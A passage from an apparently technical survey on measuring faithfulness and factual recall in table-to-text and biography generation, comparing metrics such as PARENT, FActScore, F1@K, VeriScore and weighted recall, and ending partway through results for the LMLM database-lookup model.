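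One of their examples is the drummer Michael Dahlquist. To keep the arithmetic short, the version here uses only the end of each sentence, counts single words, and assumes the table has two entries, an occupation (drummer) and a birthplace (Seattle, Washington). The reference is "drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". Output A is "drummer in the California band Grateful Dead", and output B is "drummer from Seattle, Washington".

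| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | 4 of 7 | 2 of 4 |
| Ordinary F1 on shared words | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| PARENT precision | 4/7 = 0.57 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall against the reference | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| Recall against the table | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| PARENT score | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Output A puts Dahlquist in the wrong band, but ordinary overlap scores it higher than output B because it shares "in", "the" and "band" with the reference. PARENT scores output B higher because it gives credit for "Washington", which is in the table, and does not penalise the omission of "Silkworm", which is not. On the full sentences, BLEU also scores A above B (0.79 to 0.73), while PARENT scores B above A (0.84 to 0.76).

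Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT against 8,800 human choices between pairs of sentences. Across four types of system, its correlation with human preferences was 0.91, compared with 0.55 for BLEU. Across 13 settings of a single model, PARENT's correlation was 0.76 and ROUGE's was −0.59, so a developer who tuned the model by ROUGE would have tended to pick the worse settings. On individual pairs of sentences, however, PARENT matched human choices only 60% of the time, against 56% for BLEU, so it can rank systems but is a poor check on any one biography. On WebNLG, where the references match the facts, its advantage over BLEU was small (0.85 against 0.82).

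PARENT's precision gives full credit to any phrase in the reference, including "Silkworm". Dhingra and colleagues accepted this because a system was very unlikely to produce that name unless it was in the table. This weakness matters more now than in 2019 because a current language model may have been trained on Dahlquist's Wikipedia article. PARENT would then give it credit for a claim the table doesn't support.

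### Two ways to train on flawed references

Tian and colleagues tried to make the model hold back words that the table does not back. Their method, confident decoding, gives each word a confidence score

C = A + (1 − A) × P

where A, between 0 and 1, measures how much the table influenced the choice of word. P is the word's probability according to a second language model that learns mainly stock phrasing. A word can therefore score well either by coming from the table or by being part of the standard wording. Suppose "born" and "attorney" both have A = 0.3. If P is 0.9 for "born" and 0.01 for "attorney", their confidence scores are 0.93 and 0.31.

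During training, the system tends to drop low-scoring words from the reference and learn from the rest, so words such as "Caporegime" gradually have less effect on what it learns. When generating text, it favours high-scoring words. In some versions it also replaces each low-scoring word with a blank marker, which it deletes at the end. The sentence about Lino now ends "is an American", which is a reasonable inference from his birthplace in Brooklyn.

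Human raters examined 500 sentences from each system and called a sentence faithful only if the table or the reference supported everything in it. Confident decoding raised the share of faithful sentences from 79.6% to 86.8% for one type of model. Coverage, the share of table cells mentioned, fell from 39.4% to 37.8%, while fluency hardly changed. The average table has about 12 filled cells, so confident decoding omits roughly one more fact in every five sentences.

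A second type of model lost fluency instead. With a strict threshold for blanking words, faithfulness rose from 75.6% to 84.8% and coverage held steady, but the share of fully fluent sentences fell from 95.2% to 89.6%. Encouraging longer sentences raised coverage to 40.2% but lowered faithfulness to 80.8% and fluency to 85.4%. A milder threshold avoided these losses but raised faithfulness only to 79.4%.

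*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) left the model and the references unchanged and labelled each training example by how much unsupported material it contained. The five labels range from cleanest to noisiest, and the model receives the label along with the table. It can then learn to associate noisier labels with extra facts. When generating a new biography, the user supplies the cleanest label.

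The simpler measure of noise is the share of the reference's words that are missing from the table. This wrongly penalises reasonable inferences. For example, one reference describes Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager. His table has no occupation field, but the names of his clubs make the occupation clear.

Filippova's alternative uses two models, only one of which gets the table as input. If the table gives a birth month, the model with the table can predict the month, while the other has to spread its probability over all twelve. The reverse happens when the reference contains "a french writer" and the table lists only the profession. The model with the table gives "writer" a high probability straight after "a", so it gives "french" a lower probability than the other model does. The noise score is the share of words that the model with the table predicts incorrectly and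 that have a higher probability under the model without it.

Raters then compared the outputs for 200 people, including those of Tian and colleagues' system.

| System | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Fluent | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 51% | 67% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Noise labels from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Noise labels from two models | 66% | 80% | 96% | 4.5 |
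| Confident decoding | 68% | 92% | 95% | 4.1 |

Labels from the two models raised faithfulness by 15 points with no loss of coverage or fluency, and Filippova concludes that faithfulness need not reduce coverage. However, recall on the automatic metric PARENT fell from 42.0 to 40.3. Labels from word overlap produced more fully faithful sentences but covered slightly fewer cells, so some trade-off remained. Both kinds of label worked much better than training on only the cleanest fifth of the data, which cut PARENT recall to 37.7 and barely improved precision.

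Confident decoding has a much lower faithful score in Filippova's evaluation than in Tian and colleagues' own, at least partly because the raters applied different standards. Tian and colleagues' raters accepted facts found only in the reference, while Filippova's accepted only facts supported by the table or general background knowledge. Filippova's raters could also choose "mostly faithful", and often did for plausible inferences.

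A good opening sentence includes only some of the facts in the infobox, so covering 4.5 cells out of 12 does not amount to a factual recall of 38%. Coverage can show that one system mentions fewer facts than another, but not whether the missing facts should have been included.

### What current models add and omit

Most developers now give a large language model the facts, some instructions and perhaps a few examples, without training it on thousands of references. Mismatched references can still cause problems when researchers train on them or use them for evaluation. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) includes an input that gives a year (2016), a film (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn), but no actress, while the reference names Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA, a model that fills in words over several passes instead of writing from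 left to right, named Maisie Williams. After further training, it named Colin Hanks. A sentence about the role alone would have been faithful to the input.

Further training also lowered LLaDA's share of faithful outputs from 47% to 27%. This would fit the idea that models learn to make up facts by imitating reference texts that say more than the table, but the evaluation covered only 30 outputs per model, too few to establish it.

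Omissions are easier to see in WebNLG, because every triple in the input belongs in the text. Priyanka and colleagues compared prompted models with T5-large, an older model they trained on the dataset. One researcher checked the texts that Nemotron 3 Ultra and T5-large wrote from the same 110 sets of triples, and a second reviewed the disputed cases. Nemotron, given instructions and three examples, added unsupported content in nine texts and omitted a fact in one. T5-large added unsupported content in three, but garbled names or contradicted the facts in ten and omitted at least one fact in eleven.

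In this small sample, the current model had nearly perfect recall of the facts it received, but about 8% of its texts added information that was not in the input. Some additions in the wider test were slight. For example, given a triple that names a footballer's club, a model may write that he "plays for" that club, although he may have left it years ago.

Reference-based scores did not reflect this difference. On the 2017 version of WebNLG, T5-large scored higher than Nemotron on both BLEU (58.6 against 55.5) and PARENT (0.69 against 0.67). T5-large had been trained to write like the references, and both measures give higher scores to text that resembles them.

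Priyanka and colleagues also had two other language models judge every output against the triples. The judges were good at finding omissions. One identified ten of T5-large's eleven incomplete texts and the other nine, and both identified Nemotron's only one. According to one judge, the share of T5-large's texts with a missing fact rose from 3% for one or two triples to 27% for four or more. But the researchers had also found unsupported additions in twelve of the two models' texts, and the judges flagged only one of these. The judges' estimate that prompted models make faithfulness errors in 2% to 10% of texts therefore mostly counts other errors.

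Measured error rates also depend on which model judges the texts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models 2,847 sets of facts on Czech and Slovak subjects. Some sets were true, some had their names and dates swapped, and others contained fictional entities. For the two largest models, the judge Kimi K3 found unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of texts and missing facts in 0.3% to 0.5%, depending on whether the model had classed the input as true, altered or fictional. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found unsupported information in 3.2% to 10.7% and missing facts in 0.1% to 0.2%.

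Kimi agreed with human ratings much more closely than DeepSeek did, so its figures deserve more weight. Kimi was still more lenient than the human raters, especially on true inputs, and Priyanka and colleagues' results suggest that judges overlook small additions. The real rate for large models is probably above 0.7%, but nobody has measured it by hand on a large scale.

The three smallest models did far worse. Kimi flagged additions in 3.6% to 12.8% of their texts and omissions in 7.1% to 9.7%. Average faithfulness ranged from 3.49 out of 5 for the smallest model to 4.96 for one of the two largest. *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (2025) reported the opposite trend in older models.

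The altered facts tested whether parametric knowledge would override the input, and sometimes it did. Given 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is correct but not supported by the input. On average, though, faithfulness was only 0.05 points lower for altered facts than for true ones.

Lango and Dušek found a much larger effect in Llama 3.3. Their automatic judge flagged additions in 2.7% of the texts Llama 3.3 wrote from true facts and 20.9% of those it wrote from altered ones, while omissions stayed at about 8%. But the judge was also Llama 3.3, and it flagged twice as many additions on altered facts (6.9% against 3.4%) for their rule-based program, which has no parametric knowledge. Some of the increase must therefore come from the judge or from the odd combinations of names in the input.

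All these tests ask a model to restate a short list. Errors are much more common when it has to choose what to say about a larger table. For *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) collected Wikipedia tables on events from February to May 2025, too recent for the models to have memorised, and asked the models for five statements about each table. Crowd workers checked 250 statements per model for Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and a version of DeepSeek R1. On a balanced mix of subjects, they marked 30% to 38% of the statements as incorrect or misleading, and only 4% to 7% as impossible to check against the table.

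Most of these errors came from misreading the table or miscalculating, and few came from adding outside facts. One model wrote that *Bird* had won the most awards at a film festival, but the table listed awards only for *Bird*. These models are well over a year old, so current ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

The models also made fewer errors when they attempted less. With a similar mix of subjects, 35% to 43% of statements were incorrect or misleading on an older set of tables, compared with 24% to 36% on the new ones. Onderková and colleagues attribute part of this gain in precision to simpler statements. On the older tables, models tended to calculate, for example by counting the episodes with ratings above 16%. On the new ones, they more often repeated a single entry, such as France's qualifying group, which told the reader less.

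*LongWeave* (2025), a benchmark for long texts, tests models on writing biographies from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. A judge checks whether each fact in a numbered list appears in the biography. This check measures recall directly, but a biography that included every listed fact and ten invented ones would still get full marks on it.

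## Scoring biographies: from the share of true claims to the share of facts covered

FActScore, a widely used score for biographies written by language models, penalises every unsupported claim but ignores the facts a biography leaves out, which is the opposite of LongWeave's gap. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this in *FACTSCORE* and advised developers to report the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the score. Later measures added recall, either by comparing the number of supported claims with a target number or by comparing the text with a list of facts it should contain. The choice of measure matters when deciding whether to include a doubtful claim, because the claim can raise one score and lower another.

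### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and prompted three systems with "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name. A language model drafted a split of each reply into atomic claims, and human annotators revised it. Other annotators checked the claims against the English Wikipedia and labelled each one supported, not supported or irrelevant. The annotation cost about $4 per biography.

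They scored claims because sentences were too coarse. The average sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 claims, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. For a reply y,

f(y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. Refusals drop out of the average, so they neither raise nor lower it directly. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator and count against the model. For example, one biography wrongly stated that an actress had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, and added that this is a TV show. The second claim is true, but the annotators labelled it irrelevant because it depended on the first.

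The formula gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps this assumption. The formula also counts a fact missing from Wikipedia as an error. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for evidence for 30 such claims, which ChatGPT had made about little-known people. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. Because the method judges each claim separately, a biography that merges two people can still score well.

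The released software replaces the annotators with language models. One model splits the biography into claims. For each claim, the software retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and another model judges whether the claim is true. With the best configuration for each system, the estimated score was within two percentage points of the annotators' score.

Individual verdicts were less reliable than the average, in which some of the errors cancelled out. Several versions of the checker accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, probably because of his name, although Wikipedia calls him Canadian. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared FActScore's verdicts on 786 claims with those of people who could search the whole web. The two agreed on only 70%, mainly because FActScore checks each claim against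 a single Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the correct claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because Hackford's name appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

The software also applies a length penalty, which the formula above lacks. Its manual, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, explains that the penalty applies to replies with fewer than γ claims, and that γ is 10 by default. For a reply with n claims, the code multiplies the score by

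exp(1 − γ/n) if n is at most γ, and by 1 otherwise.

BLEU uses the same kind of penalty for short translations. With γ at 10, a biography of eight claims keeps 78% of its score, one of five claims keeps 37%, and one of two claims keeps 2%. A biography of eleven claims keeps all of its score, so the penalty deters one-line answers but does not reward a fuller biography.

### The 2023 results

The three systems were InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine, so the study is still a useful comparison of a grounded system with two ungrounded ones, although all three are now of historical interest only. The last two rows of the table follow from the published figures.

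| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per reply | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score with refusals counted as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Supported claims per reply (approximate) | 11 | 20 | 29 |

PerplexityAI had the highest precision and also made the most claims. Its average reply contained about nine more supported claims than ChatGPT's and about three fewer unsupported ones. Grounding therefore did not require a trade-off between precision and detail here, although the systems differed in more than search. Counting refusals as zero cuts ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT from 16 points to 8.

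The test also suited PerplexityAI, a search engine that could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. One of these claims was that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Seven more had no support on the relevant pages, five were matters of opinion, often copied from a quotation, and three were annotators' mistakes. Citations were no guide to accuracy, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one.

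Precision fell sharply for people who appear less often in training data. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. Kalai and colleagues' analysis of one-off facts would predict this drop for a model working from parametric knowledge. PerplexityAI's score also fell by about half, even though it could look people up and everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page.

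### Raising precision by saying less

Min and colleagues also automatically scored Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models. Their FActScores were about equal because both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 46. A Vicuna biography therefore had about 18 supported claims and 27 unsupported ones, compared with about 7 and 10 for Alpaca.

A short biography can also score higher than a long one by the same model. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people at five lengths and checked the claims against Wikipedia and, where that failed, against Google results. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

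They tested three explanations. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones. They changed a fact in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the unaltered sentence. Another was that the model loses accuracy as the preceding text gets longer. But the precision of a 200-word section on a person's career stayed at about 92% to 93% whether the section before it had 100 words or more than 400.

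The remaining explanation was that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. To test this, they compared 400 words on one subject with 200 words on each of two subjects, and combined the results so that both settings covered the same subjects equally. Writing at length on one subject lowered precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and career, for example, precision was 86.0% instead of 88.3%. They call this "facts exhaustion" and consider it the main cause, although they tested only GPT-4o.

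If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the 400 words added to a 100-word biography are true. Leaving those words out would raise the FActScore by four points, but it would remove eight or nine true claims for each false one.

Favouring brevity in training does not reliably improve precision either. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports that a model trained to prefer the shortest of several answers made very few claims and still had poor precision. The default length penalty could explain part of that result, if the researchers kept it. Choosing the shortest answer also differs from choosing the facts a model is surest of, as GPT-4o seems to have done when asked for 100 words.

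Adding trivial claims also raises the score. Suppose a biography makes ten claims, six of them supported. Adding ten safe ones, such as "she was a person" and "she had a career", raises precision from 60% to 80% without telling the reader anything. The software that splits sentences into claims can produce the same effect even if the writer doesn't intend it. One such program extracted four overlapping claims from a single remark about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

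*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes weighting each claim by its relevance and importance to the question before computing precision. If the ten safe claims above each had a weight of 0.1 and the others a weight of 1, padding would raise precision only from 60% to 64%. Weighting makes padding less effective, but a biography with only one important, correct sentence would still score 100%.

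### F1@K: a target number of facts

In 2024, Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced a way to include recall in a score without listing the facts an answer should contain. They released it with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, a program that checks answers with Google. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone, discards those it labels irrelevant and runs up to five searches on each of the rest. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, SAFE's verdicts matched those of human judges on 84% of claims, but it took 28 minutes and cost about $0.49 per answer.

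Their score, F1@K, assumes that a complete answer has K supported facts. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, then

precision = S/T and recall = min(1, S/K)

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, or zero if S is zero. When S is below K, this simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K).

This is the ordinary F1 for a summary that should contain K facts, so adding a claim again raises the expected score if its chance of being supported exceeds half the current score. Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and the formula becomes 2S/(S + T), which depends only on precision. Adding a claim then helps only if its chance of being supported exceeds the current precision.

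The change at K is abrupt. The table uses a target of 26 and a writer whose precision stays at 65%. The last column gives the approximate probability of being correct above which adding one more claim raises the expected score.

| Supported claims | All claims | Recall | F1@26 | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 28% |
| 25 | 38.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 39% |
| 26 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 65% |
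| 39 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 65% |

When a biography has 13 supported claims, adding a birth year that is twice as likely to be wrong as right raises the score on average, but at 26 supported claims the same guess lowers it. The 13 facts added between the third row and the fourth do not raise the score. A cautious writer who makes ten claims, all supported, scores 2 × 10/(10 + 26), or 0.56. This is slightly below the 0.57 in the first row, which contains seven unsupported claims. FActScore would give the cautious text 100% and the first-row text 65%.

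*HalluLens* (2025) quotes figures from the LongFact study that show how strongly scores depend on K. GPT-4 Turbo's F1@K was 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of any model, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, which implies a recall of about 61%, or 39 supported facts per answer. A 2026 audit also found that scores shift with K and with the source of evidence.

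### VeriScore: fewer and fuller claims

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept F1@K but changed which statements count towards it. FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in a text, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and "I am 1000% better" from another. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. Its extractor also reads the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name during extraction, without SAFE's separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements.

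These changes affect both precision and recall in F1@K. Under SAFE, the four claims about Longwood House add four to S, bringing it four closer to K. A fuller claim adds only one, and it is harder to satisfy because every part of it needs support. VeriScore still gives each verifiable claim the same weight, so it does not prevent a writer from adding true but unimportant facts.

VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and has a model judge it against up to ten results. It labels a claim "unsupported" whether the results contradict it or are inconclusive, so an obscure but correct detail lowers the score as much as a false date. The label mostly means that the search was inconclusive. When annotators judged 320 claims from their search results, they found 55% supported, fewer than 3% contradicted, and 42% inconclusive, sometimes because the claim was vague or because no result connected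 its parts.

Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of text, as the median number of claims the tested models made. K was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. GPT-4o had the best biography score, 56.7, and a small Gemma model had the worst, 4.6. The newer of two GPT-3.5 versions scored 38.1, and the older scored 45.9. Song and colleagues attribute the newer version's lower scores to its shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences across all tasks, compared with 16 for the older version. They say it is debatable whether longer answers should always score higher.

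Because K is taken from the models under test, a model's recall also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If a developer adds several wordy models, K rises and the other models lose recall although their biographies have not changed. Small differences in how K is defined also affect the score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge, sets K to the median number of supported claims. If a typical biography makes 26 claims, 17 of them supported, this definition lowers K from 26 to 17 and raises the score in the table's first row from 0.57 to 0.70.

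A more basic limitation of F1@K, whatever the value of K, is that it counts every fact equally, so a biography of a prime minister could reach full recall with 26 true statements about childhood.

### Recall against a list of reference facts

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replaced the target number with a list of actual facts. For each prompt, their system retrieves documents, using Wikipedia for biographies and Google for LongFact. A language model extracts facts from the documents, and a clustering step removes duplicates. Another model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The system rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, giving r and s, and computes

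importance = αr + βs

where α and β set the balance between the two and both equal 1 in the combined version. A judge then decides whether the biography states or clearly implies each fact on the list. Plain recall is the share of facts covered. Weighted recall is

(sum of the importance of the covered facts) / (sum of the importance of all the listed facts).

Suppose a list has three facts about a scientist. Her main discovery is rated 5 for both relevance and salience, so its importance is 2. Her university is rated 3 for relevance and 2 for salience, for an importance of 0.75, and a minor prize is rated 2 and 1, for 0.25. A biography that mentions only the discovery has a plain recall of 1/3 but a weighted recall of 2/3. A fact rated 1 on both scales has no weight, so omitting it doesn't lower the weighted recall.

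Jafari and colleagues tested six fairly small or inexpensive models on FActScore's 183 people. The table gives each model's precision, plain recall, and number of claims made per fact on the list.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Claims per listed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 3.0% | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 5.0% | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% | 4.8% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 9.1% | 2.5 |
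| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.0% | 9.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% | 10.9% | 3.1 |

### Why these scores are so low

ChatGPT scored 58.3% on the same people in 2023, and Zhao and colleagues measured more than 90% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini is weaker than GPT-4o, but this is unlikely to explain a fall to 13.3%. Much of the difference probably comes from the evidence.

FActScore's software runs a new search of the person's Wikipedia page for each claim. Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents once for the whole biography and check every claim against them. A claim that the documents don't cover counts as unsupported, even if another page confirms it. Claims not covered by the documents were the largest group for every model and type of text, and were much more common than claims the evidence contradicted.

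The documents also seem to have contained few facts. The average list for a biography had 11.4 facts, whereas Min and colleagues found 29 claims in the average human-written biography. GPT-4o-mini made 2.5 claims per listed fact, or about 28 per biography. If each listed fact could support only one claim, precision could not exceed about 40% even if every claim were true. This is only a rough limit, because a single fact can support several claims and the extraction may have missed some facts.

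GPT-4o-mini covered only about one of the 11.4 facts. A shortage of evidence doesn't explain this, since a shorter list should be easier to cover. The instructions for making the list may be partly responsible. They ask for facts that are "specific and unique" or offer "something unusual", and tell the model to avoid general statements. A biography that gives someone's nationality and profession may therefore get no credit for them. Some listed facts also combine several details. One example gives an actor's breakout role, the series, the network and the years it ran, and a strict judge could give a biography no credit for that fact if it omits the years.

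The sample includes many obscure people, which lowers both scores because small models know little about them. Retrieval quality may also have varied from person to person. For four of the six models, average F1 was below both average precision and average recall. For Llama-3.1-8B, average F1 was 4.0%, while precision was 8.0% and recall was 5.0%. Each biography's F1 lies between its precision and recall, so this can happen only if precision was higher for some people and recall was higher for others. Long documents for some people and short ones for others would produce this pattern.

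Jafari and colleagues did not measure these effects separately. Readers can use their scores to compare models under the same conditions, but a precision of 14% does not mean that 86% of the statements were false. Their conclusion that models do much better on precision than on recall is also too broad. It holds for biographies, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

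### Does more detail cost precision?

Jafari and colleagues saw the trade-off only in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the most verbose model. On LongFact, it made 8.1 claims per listed fact, while the others made between 4.1 and 5.3. It had the highest recall, 44.4%, and the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 claims per listed fact and had nearly the same recall, 42.6%, with the highest precision, 38.6%. The researchers conclude that longer answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality.

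Even Gemini, which led on both precision and recall, shows no trade-off in biographies. But comparing different models cannot show whether adding detail lowers precision, because a model that knows more can do better on both measures. The relevant test is to vary the length of one model's answers. Zhao and colleagues did this, and precision fell by four points as the answers got longer. This is compatible with Gemini's result, because even a model that knows more than others has to use less reliable facts as it writes more.

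Recall looks somewhat better when facts are weighted by importance, because the models covered the few most important facts better than the whole list. Salience mattered most for the top fact, which suggests that models tend to mention what a person is best known for. Relevance to the question became more useful for choosing facts as the list grew longer. A short biography may therefore have low unweighted recall and still contain most of what a reader needs.

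### Other lists, other recall

Recall also depends on who writes the reference list. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VeriFact* on general questions, using a benchmark called FactRBench. For 649 questions, they collected answers from four leading models of the time and kept the facts that passed a check against Google results. For another 447, they took facts from highly rated Reddit answers.

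GPT-4o had an overall precision of 83.3% and recall of 52.4%. Its recall was 77.1% against the lists made from models' answers and 16.5% against those from Reddit. The 77.1% is partly inflated because GPT-4o had helped write the model-based lists. Qwen2.5-32B, which had not, showed a smaller but still wide gap, with 62.8% and 16.9%. Liu and colleagues think the gap arises because people's answers vary more than models' do. If so, answers score higher against a model-based list when they resemble what other models say. The questions in the two groups also differed, so the source of the list may not explain the whole gap.

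One of their examples shows that recall can detect an incomplete answer when precision does not. Asked why English is not the official language of the United States, Llama-3.1-70B replied that English is the most widely spoken language but has no official status at the federal level. (The question predates the March 2025 executive order that made English the official language.) Every claim passed the check, so precision was 100%, but the reply gave no reason and its recall was 34%.

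They also found that splitting a text badly can inflate precision. One text said that gold could lose 20% to 50% of its value if demand for jewellery disappeared, and SAFE extracted the claim without the condition. When annotators restored missing context to such claims, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them, and many moved from supported to contradicted. VeriFact, their extraction method, uses three language models to find and repair incomplete claims. Missing context affects explanations more than biographies, which mostly consist of simple statements.

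Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, measure coverage by subject and not by individual fact. Their method, ICAT, starts from a list of aspects that an answer should address, written by people or by a language model. An answer about the health effects of coffee, for example, should mention harms such as disturbed sleep as well as benefits. Coverage is the share of aspects that at least one verified claim addresses, and the overall score is

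ICAT = (1 + β²) × factuality × coverage / (β² × factuality + coverage)

where factuality is the share of claims that pass the check. With β at 1 this is the ordinary F1, and a higher β gives coverage more weight. A false claim earns no coverage, so a writer cannot gain credit for a subject by inventing something about it. But one true claim is enough for each aspect. A biography with one correct sentence each on early life, career and family would get full marks if those were the three aspects, even if it left out the person's main achievement.

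*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer against a fixed set of source texts. The score is the share of relevant facts in those texts that the answer covers. Unlike F1@K, the method also lists the missing facts, so a writer can add them.

They tried three ways of finding the gaps. The first splits the answer and sources into claims and tests which claims imply which others. For example, an answer that says someone was born in Paris in 1900 also covers the claim that the person was born in 1900. This method is thorough but slow, because it compares nearly every pair. With 30 claims in the answer and 100 in the sources, it needs 15,900 comparisons. The second turns the texts into questions and compares the answers found in each text. The third gives a language model the question, the sources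 and the answer, and asks it what is missing. This simple method worked surprisingly well, though it was less robust and gave less detailed results.

A list of separate facts cannot capture everything a good answer needs, such as the order of events or the link between cause and effect. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 everyday research questions, each based on a photograph. Language models wrote the marking schemes and experts checked them. The schemes record which points matter most and how they relate, and a program converts them into yes-or-no criteria for a judge. For 98% of the questions, the scheme needed something beyond isolated facts. Even the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 58.7%. Min and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in a biography of Mary I of England. Its claims were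 accurate, and it covered her removal from the succession, but it omitted how she regained her place and became queen.

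## LMLM and KARLA: models that query a database in mid-sentence

SlotSum looked up facts only after writing the template. In two newer systems, LMLM and KARLA, the language model stops partway through a sentence, queries a database and writes the rest once it has the answer. At their best, both systems more than doubled the share of supported claims in biographies by small models, and the biographies did not get shorter. When the database has no answer, LMLM inserts the word "unknown", while KARLA has the model guess.

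### How LMLM learns to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained LMLM from scratch on about 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text. Before training, they added a query to the text ahead of each specific fact. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, a query for Napoleon's birth date comes after "on", followed by the database's answer and then the date itself.

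The researchers could not annotate all of Wikipedia by hand, so they worked in stages. First, GPT-4o annotated a small sample of passages. Because it could see each passage in full, it sometimes wrote queries for facts that nothing earlier in the text suggested. To filter these out, the researchers deliberately undertrained a second model, which gave such queries a low probability, and discarded the least predictable tenth of the queries. They then trained a third model on the cleaned sample and used it to annotate the rest. Its annotations also became the database, which holds 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities.

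Training then minimises

L = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where xₜ is the t-th token, and mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and 1 for almost all the others. This is the ordinary training loss with the database's answers hidden from it. LMLM gains nothing by predicting the answer to its own query, so it has little reason to memorise Napoleon's birth date. It still has to learn when to query, what to ask for and how to use the reply. The date appears again in the sentence after the lookup, and there it does count, but by then the model can copy it.

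Two tests suggest that this mostly worked. In the first, which used facts about invented authors, the training loss on the returned values stayed high, whereas an ordinary model's loss fell quickly. In the second, the researchers switched the database off. The FActScore of the largest LMLM, which has 382 million parameters, fell from 31.9% to 12.8%, slightly below the 14.0% of an ordinary model trained on the same text. But the smallest LMLM scored 14.9% without its database, compared with 10.7% for its ordinary counterpart. The researchers accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

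### What the lookups gained

FActScore, the share of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports, is the main test for both systems. Zhao and colleagues used the first 100 people on the FActScore list. The last column of the table is the unpenalised score multiplied by the number of claims.

| Model | FActScore | Without length penalty | Claims per biography | Supported claims (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
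| Ordinary model, 382M | 14.0% | 16.6% | 32.4 | 5 |
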